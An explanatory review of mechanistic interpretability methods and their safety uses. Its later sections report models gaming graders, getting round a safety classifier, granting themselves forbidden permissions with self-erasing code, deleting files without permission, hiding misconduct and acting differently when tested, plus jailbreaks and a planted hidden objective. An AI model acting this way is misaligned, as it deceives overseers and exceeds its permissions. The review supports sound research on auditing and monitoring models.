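We should expect some rival explanations because there are so many possible circuits. Suppose 30 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the logit difference. They form about a billion subsets with totals between 0 and 30, so on average about 360,000 subsets have totals in the same interval of width 0.01. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this argument for circuits, under assumptions that include roughly additive effects.

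They conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active in the model at once, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, like head B in the example, the model should have kept working. Perhaps the edges the two circuits share are essential, or the other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

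The smallest circuit they found has three edges and prefers the right name on 86.7% of prompts. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one late head, and then to the output. This head is one of two that Wang and colleagues classified as negative name movers, which *lower* the right name's logit in the intact model. It probably helps in this circuit because the test sets its query and key inputs to zero, so it attends about equally to every position. It would then lower each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs, which hurts the repeated name, the wrong answer, most. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

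Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, since they found good circuits without any of them. But they did so only after splitting the task into its two sentence patterns. The right name always comes first in one pattern and second in the other, so a circuit for just one pattern could succeed without detecting the repetition. On the full task, searches that excluded the three edges found no circuit above 80%.

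Stricter requirements leave fewer rival explanations. When the researchers ran edge pruning with different random seeds and trained it only to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. When they trained it to match the model's whole output distribution, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34%.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Finding a circuit shows only which parts of a network matter. To test a claim about the algorithm those parts carry out, researchers use causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher proposes an algorithm and maps each of its variables to a place in the network's activations. If the proposal is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the matching activations.

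Suppose a network receives four items and has to answer "yes" if the items match in both the first pair and the second, or in neither. The proposed algorithm computes two variables, *left* (whether the first two items match) and *right* (whether the last two do), then compares them. An interchange intervention tests *left* by activation patching, as the MIB benchmark did for the carry in addition. On the input A, A, B, C, *left* is true and *right* is false, so the answer is "no". On D, E, F, F, *left* is false. If the researcher copies the activations that supposedly store *left* from the second run into the first, both variables should be false, and the network should answer "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

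This test is stricter than an ablation because the network must give a particular new answer, whereas an ablation may show only that the old answer got worse.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the opposite prediction, that the behaviour should survive when the experimenter replaces activations with their values on other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. In the example, the experimenter could replace the activations for *left* with those from any other input whose first two items match. A vague hypothesis can pass this test too easily. If the hypothesis is that every activation depends on the entire input, no other input is equivalent, so the experimenter replaces nothing.

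Both tests require a guess about where the network stores a variable, which may not be in any particular set of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that did best at locating variables on the MIB benchmark, learns the location. It rotates the activation vector into new coordinates and trains the rotation by gradient descent so that swapping a few of the coordinates produces the algorithm's answers. The user has to choose how many coordinates to swap, but a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too.

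A variable can be misdescribed even when the score is perfect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports a perfect match for lexical entailment, the relation by which "dog" implies "animal". Further analysis showed that the representation could be split into the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the interventions can succeed even if the network never stores the relation there.

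### A patch that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found another way for such a search to mislead. To patch a single direction *v* of length 1 from prompt A into prompt B, one computes

*patched activation = activation on B + (v · activation on A − v · activation on B) v*

Suppose the activation has two coordinates and is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching either coordinate alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Now suppose we patch from A into B along *v* = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two coordinate directions. The dot products of the activations with *v* are 1/√2 on A and −1/√2 on B, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activation, giving (0, 1). The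 second coordinate is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes.

The patch has used variation in a disconnected direction to activate a dormant one, which makes it falsely appear that the model uses *v* to store the difference between the prompts. The hidden layer of an MLP block has many disconnected directions. In pythia-1b, the block maps 8,192 neurons to 2,048 output coordinates, so at least 6,144 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output.

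Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in the indirect-object task. DAS identified a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also used DAS to find a direction for the same information that they confirmed with other experiments, and they argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. The two-coordinate example suggests checking for the illusion by removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. If the effect disappears, it depended on the disconnected part.

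Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed to how that team trained and evaluated DAS. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's team also points out that DAS explanations still allow people to predict and control the model. This is a good defence if the goal is control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does on ordinary prompts, because the direction stays dormant on those prompts.

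### When almost any algorithm fits

DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without that limit, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that for every output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.

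These two assumptions explain why the result holds. Because the activation identifies the input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, it can compute the algorithm's new answer and produce an activation that makes the network output that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on Pythia models for the indirect-object task, where the variable was which of the two names the sentence repeats. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In practice, though, the method didn't fit every algorithm. In the task with two pairs of items, accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that first copies the first item, probably because the map was too small.

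Several restrictions make the score informative again, including allowing only linear maps. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most powerful map was nearly perfect throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned some of the task itself. The restriction also assumes that the model stores each variable in a linear subspace. Such a subspace can contain a curve, and the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku lay mostly within six dimensions. But a model could store other variables in ways that no linear map would separate.

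Another restriction is to test the map on new content. When the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences, the nonlinear map did badly, so it had probably memorised facts about particular names.

It also helps to run the whole procedure on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates and testing them against explicit alternatives. For example, a researcher could repeat a search on 99 random networks. If the trained network were no different from these, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. Scoring higher than all of them would show that the score reflects something the network learned, but two incompatible algorithms could both pass this test. To choose between them, the researcher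 needs a swap for which they predict different answers.

### Checking every step

Interchange accuracy compares only final answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that also cover the steps in between. They require two translations for each step, one from activations to the explanation's terms and one back. For every step, the axioms then ask:

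- **Prefix equivalence:** if the explanation runs from the beginning up to this step, does its result match the network's translated activations?
- **Component equivalence:** does this step match when it starts from the network's own previous activations?
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the explanation's result replaces everything the network has computed so far, does the final answer stay the same?
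- **Component replaceability:** does the answer stay the same if the explanation replaces only this step?

Each check has an error rate *ε*, the share of inputs on which it fails. Testing whole prefixes matters because errors can build up. If ten steps each fail independently on 2% of inputs, all ten succeed on only about 82% of inputs (0.98¹⁰).

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. Its first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then check different assignments of true and false to the variables. The researchers described these neurons in two ways. A simple description lists the assignments that activate each neuron, and a more complex one uses decision trees:

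| Description of the neurons | Wrong about the neurons' states | Changes the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple description is worse at predicting what the neurons do but better at preserving the model's answer, so someone who tested only the output would have preferred the less accurate description of the neurons.

The results also depend on choices the researchers make in the translations. To translate the description back into activations, they had to set active neurons to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as active. Without this increase, replacing the neurons changed the final answer on about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the lists. The Fourier-transform explanation of modular addition passed all four checks when the researchers treated two intermediate states as equal if they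 had the same later effects. When they instead compared rounded values for the middle step, the error rate was 100%. Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the kind of evidence they need, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first two rungs distinguish between information that can be decoded from a model's activations and information the model uses. For example, an *associational* claim is that some activations predict whether a model refuses harmful requests, and an *interventional* claim is that changing those activations changes how often it refuses. A *counterfactual* claim is about a single case, for example that a particular change would have made the model refuse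 a prompt it had complied with.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. For example, some papers described patching results with phrases like "the circuit", which suggests there is only one. The figure depends on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean the findings are unreliable.

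Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can run the same prompt through a model twice and change one activation the second time. The second run shows what the model would have done with a different activation. Interpreting that change is harder. If the activation was changed along a direction that mixes honesty with politeness, the run doesn't show what the model would have done if it had been less honest but equally polite.

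Researchers also need a way to notice when two published claims conflict. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but differences in method had made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people can post replications, negative results and criticism at any time, and where the community gradually turns good practice into guidelines. They also want a way to trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

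This would help with failed replications and small corrections, which otherwise get lost in forum threads and private messages. It would work only if enough researchers took part, and it doesn't settle which tests a claim should have to pass. Lan and colleagues warn against treating their guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct.

### Usefulness as the test

Researchers may have less need to choose between rival explanations if they are equally useful. Joshi and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" view that Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind put forward in 2025. In this view, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks, because better results on internal measures such as reconstruction error or label scores don't count as progress on their own.

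A good deal of evidence supports this view. SAEs with random parts scored well on several internal measures, whereas comparisons with prompting and simple probes quickly showed where SAEs fell short. Méloux and colleagues also take seriously the idea that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. They note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

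Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the proxy. Two explanations may do equally well on the test prompts, but only one of them may hold on new prompts. Their example is the failure of SAE-based probes on data unlike their training data. A pragmatist can reply that the proxy should have included such data. That reply works when people can collect data from the conditions they care about. When they can't, they have to rely on some account of why the method works, so it matters whether that account is true.

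The purpose can also decide which explanation is better, as with the two descriptions of the formula-checking neurons. A claim about usefulness therefore needs different evidence from a claim about mechanism:

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain this information | A probe succeeds on new data and clearly beats the same probe trained on random labels |
| The model uses this information | Changing it changes the output as predicted, without relying on a disconnected direction |
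| These parts are sufficient | They reproduce the model's output on each new prompt, under more than one kind of ablation |
| These parts are necessary | Removing them breaks the behaviour on the prompts in question, even after other parts have had a chance to compensate |
| This is the only circuit | All of the above, and searches designed to find a different circuit fail to find an equally good one |
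| The model runs this algorithm | Swaps produce the predicted answers on new content with a restricted map, the intermediate steps match, and random networks and rival algorithms do worse |
| The mechanism is general | The same interventions work on other kinds of prompts, chosen in advance |
| The method is useful | It beats simple alternatives under the conditions in which people will use it |

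## Uses in AI safety

Safety researchers use interpretability to explain known failures, find problems that don't show in a model's outputs, and help decide whether a model is safe to release. Explanations of known failures are the easiest to test, because researchers can reproduce the behaviour and check whether an intervention changes it.

### Why models refuse

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced this behaviour to one direction in the residual stream, calculated as the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers removed each activation's component along it, at every layer and position, and gave the models 100 harmful instructions. Models that had refused nearly all of them now refused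 far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. The researchers also tested whether the direction was sufficient by adding it while the models processed harmless instructions, and the models refused those too.

These interventions are good evidence that models use the direction. But they don't show that it is the only one, and later work found others. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for "concept cones", sets of directions that all control refusal. A cone contains every combination

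*v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero*

where the *b* vectors are at right angles to each other. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

A toy example shows how several directions can each look like *the* refusal direction. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation (1, 1), harmless ones produce (0, 0), and the model refuses if the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Setting the first coordinate of a harmful request to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the model complies. Adding 2 to the first coordinate of a harmless request gives a sum of 2, so the model refuses. The first coordinate therefore seems necessary and sufficient for refusal, as do the second coordinate and every direction between them, which pass the same tests.

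Models refuse for different reasons, such as because a request is dangerous or too vague, or because they lack an ability. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to those for missing abilities or vague requests. But steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which means refusing requests the model should answer. An analysis of SAE latents found a core set shared by the different kinds of refusal, which may explain the similar trade-offs. Other latents are specific to one kind and affect the style of the refusal.

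Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction might therefore catch requests that the model fails to refuse. The monitor wouldn't need an SAE, since Google DeepMind's negative result for SAEs on harmful intent came from comparing them with simpler probes.

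### Tracing a failure through a graph

Attribution graphs can help show what leads a model to refuse, which a refusal direction alone does not. In graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that latents for particular dangers activate latents for harmful requests in general, which promote refusal. They also traced a jailbreak that hid a dangerous word in a puzzle. The model apparently didn't assemble the word internally before writing it, so nothing triggered a refusal at first. Once it had started to comply, latents that promote a grammatical continuation competed with refusal until the end of the sentence.

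Familiar names suppress the latents for being unable to answer, which may also explain some hallucinations. If a name is familiar but the fact asked about is not, the model may guess. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the latents for a known answer in the question about Michael Batkin, the model made up an answer.

To study unfaithful reasoning, researchers gave the model a maths problem it couldn't solve, along with an answer the user claimed to have found. The written solution looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that an intermediate number depended on the user's answer. The model had worked backwards from that answer, which someone reading only the solution could miss.

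These cases explain what happened on particular prompts, chosen from the minority where the graphs gave useful insight. They don't show how often a model invents an answer or works backwards for the same reason.

### Personas and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) traces it to SAE latents for "misaligned personas". The paper's explanation is that the model already represents these personas before fine-tuning, and bad training examples make those representations more active.

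One latent, which the researchers labelled "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. The model became more misaligned when they amplified it and less misaligned when they suppressed it. The latent also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any appeared in sampled answers. Early warning is probably its main practical use. The researchers repaired misaligned models by fine-tuning them on a small amount of harmless data. This worked even when the data was unrelated to alignment, and it doesn't require finding the latent.

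*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data amplified latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers, at a rate of 62% in the most extreme case. It also brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned answers.

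They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This makes it plausible that the personas come from fiction and similar text. But a document that activates a latent didn't necessarily help create it. Testing this would require training a model without such documents and checking whether the latent and the misalignment still appeared.

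A direction found in an already misaligned model might be a by-product of the fine-tuning rather than a cause of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore extracted a persona subspace before any fine-tuning on bad data. It tested random subspaces of the same size as controls, because directions in a model overlap so much that removing a random set may also disturb the behaviour. The early extraction and the controls make this subspace better evidence about the cause than a latent picked out after fine-tuning. Few other studies in this area report such controls.

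### An audit with a planted objective

In all these cases, the researchers knew what they were trying to explain. To test whether people can find a problem they don't know about, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective.

The objective was to exploit the faults of reward models, which score answers during training. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, chrisg777's notes on the study, outlines how the researchers built the model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 such faults, then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and finally penalised it for admitting what it was doing. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. This made it a reasonable stand-in for a model with a hidden goal.

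Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and used SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective. According to an account by the United Nations University, SAEs let the auditors identify unusual activations associated with exploiting the faults, and helped them connect the model's behaviour to particular training documents.

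The game shows that people with access to a model's internals and training data can uncover a planted objective. It doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents describing the faults the model was exploiting. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might not include such documents. A fairer test would give every team the same data but give SAEs to only some of them.

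*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) provides an open version of the model so that other researchers can test auditing methods on it. This makes controlled comparisons easier, but a method that succeeds on this model may do poorly on models with other hidden objectives, especially if its developers tuned it on this one.

### What system cards report

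A system card is a document that a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks, usually when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's first large-scale use of SAE latents to monitor training. The researchers listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and used pairs of contrasting prompts to find latents for them. They sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's strongest activation was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers dropped groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

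In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade it. In another, a bug in the task left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a latent for guilt and shame was active. Anyone reading these transcripts could have noticed what the model did, but there were a very large number of transcripts, and reviewers used the latents to choose which ones to read. The latents are useful for this even if their labels are imperfect, because a person checks each case.

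The latents are less reliable as evidence of what the model "knew". In one session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned a workaround. Latents for policy violation and secrecy were active, but a verbalizer, a tool that puts activations into words, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the latents as showing that the model was getting around a check, but not that it treated this as wrong.

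Two transcripts from earlier versions of the model were more worrying. In the first, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that disabled itself after running. A comment in the code gave a plausible technical reason for this, but the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection". In the second, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents were active when it ran the search that exposed the answer, which is consistent with an accident. The model had also written out how it would avoid looking suspicious, so the internal evidence mostly confirmed what the text already showed. Anthropic hadn't seen such cover-ups in the final version.

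### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic also tested whether internal representations affected a model's actions. The researchers took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work, and cut each one off just before that action. They then had an earlier version of the model continue each session many times while steering it with different vectors.

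Some of these vectors represented emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had studied such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because language models sometimes appear to react emotionally. According to *Gemotions*, they found 171 emotion concepts arranged by how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, and steering with them changed the model's behaviour. *Gemotions* repeats the method on Google's open Gemma 4 31B with 171,000 generated stories, ten for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics. None of this requires the model to feel anything, since a vector for fear could influence a model's output in the same way as a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge.

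Steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions *more* common. Steering it towards frustration, paranoia, or a perfectionist, cautious or analytical character made them less common. The likely reason is that the positive emotion vectors made the model stop to reason less often before acting, while the other vectors made it do so more often. In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps, which fits this explanation. Because the two kinds of evidence agree, this is one of the better-supported results in the card, although it comes from a version of the model in which the problem was more pronounced than in the final one.

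The same experiments showed that high activation of a latent isn't a simple measure of risk for monitoring, because it can come before either a harmful action or a refusal. When the researchers amplified a latent for "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model was searching for credentials, the model often refused to continue. When they suppressed the latent, the model also stopped searching, but went back to ordinary ways of doing the task instead of refusing. In some other sessions, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely and strong amplification made it less likely.

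Anthropic had less success explaining why training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. A single latent's effect on behaviour often changed during training and had no clear relation to the change in the latent's activation. In some cases, the researchers learned more by searching the training data for commands and phrases from the misbehaviour. Interpretability studies of training should probably report plain text search as a baseline more often.

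### Does the model act differently in a test?

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its behaviour in safety tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) reported cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. The awareness was easy to detect in those cases, but a model can also represent a situation as a test without mentioning it.

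Anthropic looked for such cases in Mythos Preview by applying the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies in simulated audits, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. It found no sign of awareness, written or internal, in 83.0% of the replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. In most of the 7.6%, the model hadn't written anything about a test. Of about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions, only seven, or roughly 0.3%, showed internal awareness, so the verbalizer evidently responds to some difference between audits and ordinary work. But real sessions rarely involve the high-stakes situations that audits simulate, so the 0.3% may understate the verbalizer's false-alarm rate in such situations.

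A second method used a probe built by subtracting the average activations on prompts that didn't mention a test from the average on prompts that did. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results, although both methods clearly flagged some of the same transcripts.

To find out whether the awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic inhibited three vectors in an early version of the model: one for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for acting differently when observed. The steering strength was about a tenth of a typical activation's length, close to the highest strength that didn't make the model produce strange output. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly in helping people with harmful requests, with smaller effects on obeying harmful system prompts and on deception. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered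 model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic also steered with random control vectors, built from pairs of sentences like "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These vectors had smaller or nonsignificant effects, which is good evidence that steering alone didn't cause the whole increase. But the controls had nothing to do with safety, so they don't rule out that the test vectors also represent ordinary suspicion. A request for weapons material is suspicious whether or not it's a test, and reducing suspicion would make the model more likely to help. Inhibiting a vector for suspicion of dishonest people, unrelated to testing, would help separate these explanations.

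These results may not hold for later models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that evaluation awareness wasn't distorting that model's results much yet, but predicted that later models would get better at recognising tests and mention doing so less often. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, seems to fit the first part of that prediction. Citing its system card, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Another model assigns the scores, and a 6 means that the internal readouts appear to connect the awareness to a choice the audited model made. These percentages count transcripts, so they aren't comparable with the 7.6% of replies for Mythos Preview.

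cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The model also wrote about its suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports, so the second half of Mowshowitz's prediction has not clearly come true.

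An outside experiment suggests that recognising a test may have a large effect on a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and, in some runs, added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one line in one task. But if it holds more widely, some of the newest model's good results may depend on its recognising the test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside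 the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Without an estimate of the effect of awareness, nobody can tell how much of that improvement would carry over to real use.

### What a safety case can rest on

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. It claims that severe, undetected misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour is very unlikely. This claim rests partly on the company's alignment assessment, which includes evidence from interpretability. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

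Interpretability tools are more useful for finding problems than for showing that there are none. When a latent or a readout points to something suspicious, researchers can look at the transcript, reproduce the behaviour and intervene, even if the tool misses other problems. In one training task, for instance, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable whose name suggested that it hadn't. The verbalizer's output described this as a trick to fool a checker. Anthropic didn't test whether any internal reasoning about a grader caused the behaviour, but the misleading variable is visible in the code.

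A search that finds nothing is informative only if the tool would probably have found the problem. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden problem before the search, *s* the share of such problems the tools detect, and *f* the rate of false alarms. Then

*p(problem, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

Suppose the prior probability that a model has a hidden problem (*p*) and the tools' false-positive rate (*f*) are both 10%. If the tools detect 90% of such problems (*s* = 90%), a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to about 1.2%. If they detect only 20%, the probability falls to about 9%. Nobody knows *s* for a current frontier model.

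Researchers can estimate how often auditors detect problems by planting some and counting how many the auditors find. If auditors found 20 out of 20 independently planted problems, researchers could be 95% confident that the auditors would detect at least 86% of problems of that kind. The auditing game had only one planted objective, which is far too few for this estimate, and researchers would still have to argue that real problems resemble the planted ones.

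The optimistic case is that interpretability can be useful without being complete, and that the alternatives are getting weaker. The obvious alternative is to read a model's written reasoning, which is easy and often revealing. But most of the evaluation awareness detected in Mythos Preview was absent from the text. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 also didn't always mention that it was being tested or graded. Anthropic's interpretability analyses also indicated that the model represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If models write down less of what drives their behaviour, a partial view of their internals becomes more valuable, because it may be the only warning available.

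Sceptics can accept all of that and still deny that the method supports a claim of safety. The tools sometimes disagree, labels can be wrong, and a latent may be missing only because the dictionary never learned it. The people who make release decisions also have no agreed rule for combining these findings with the many others they must consider. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the resulting risk assessments "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that it raised its own estimate from "very low" to "low" because of the models' behaviour in a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

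At present, studying a model's circuits and features can give auditors useful leads, but failing to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. A null result could carry more weight if the company published how often its auditors detected planted problems they hadn't seen before, measured on the model it was about to release.

Training could also make that rate outdated. If developers reward a model when a detector doesn't fire, the model may learn to represent the same thing in a way the detector misses, and the misbehaviour can continue undetected. Anthropic says it never used latent activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, though it did sometimes fix training problems that the latents had revealed. Such fixes are much safer than training against the detector, but repeated many times they could still favour problems the detector misses. Developers would reduce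 that risk by keeping some detectors out of development and using them only for the final check.

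## Uses and risks for privacy

Researchers also use neurons, circuits and latents to find personal information in a model and stop it from leaking. A model may have memorised a text word for word, such as an email in its training data. It may also have learned a fact about someone, such as a phone number, that it can give however the question is worded. While the model processes a prompt, its activations also contain whatever the user wrote. The weights store memorised texts and facts, so every copy of the model includes them. Data from a prompt disappears after the run unless someone saves the text or the activations.

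### Where a model stores a text

To test for memorised text, researchers give the model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. They then compare memorised passages with others, using gradients or patching to find the parts of the model responsible for the memorisation.

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) found an attention head in layer 1 of GPT-Neo 125M that attends to rare tokens more consistently than any other head. One hypothesis is that the model uses a passage's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. By contrast, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a study in which switching off attention blocks in the highest layers reduced recitation while preserving performance. The two findings may be compatible, since early layers could recognise a passage and late ones could write it out. But *Guess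 or Recall?* also cites evidence that a memorised paragraph depends on many trigger tokens, with the model's ordinary language ability filling the gaps, which would mean that recitation can't be traced to a single place in the model.

Researchers often look for "privacy neurons", the neurons that contribute most to predicting a particular personal detail. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) scores neurons with integrated gradients, scaling the activations of the block that contains each neuron from zero to their real values. The data owner first attacks the fine-tuned model and keeps only records for which the fine-tuned model ranks the true detail first and the original model doesn't. This excludes details that the model knew before fine-tuning or could easily guess. The method then replaces each detail with a placeholder, such as a tag for a first name, and looks for the neurons responsible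 for the difference. Because a tag isn't a name, neurons that respond to any real name might also score highly. Substituting another person's name would control for this.

### Planted data as an answer key

Attribution methods always return some set of neurons, but nobody knows which weights store a given phone number. Comparing two methods shows only whether they agree. Some researchers therefore plant data in weights they have chosen.

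Chang and colleagues' INJ benchmark trains only selected neurons on a text and checks whether a method can find them. Their second benchmark, DEL, removes the neurons a method has picked and checks what the model forgets. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that integrated gradients and two pruning-based methods were good at localisation, but on DEL every method struggled to erase one text without damaging the model's memory of others. The neurons selected in INJ may be easier to find than those that store text naturally, because training concentrated a text in them.

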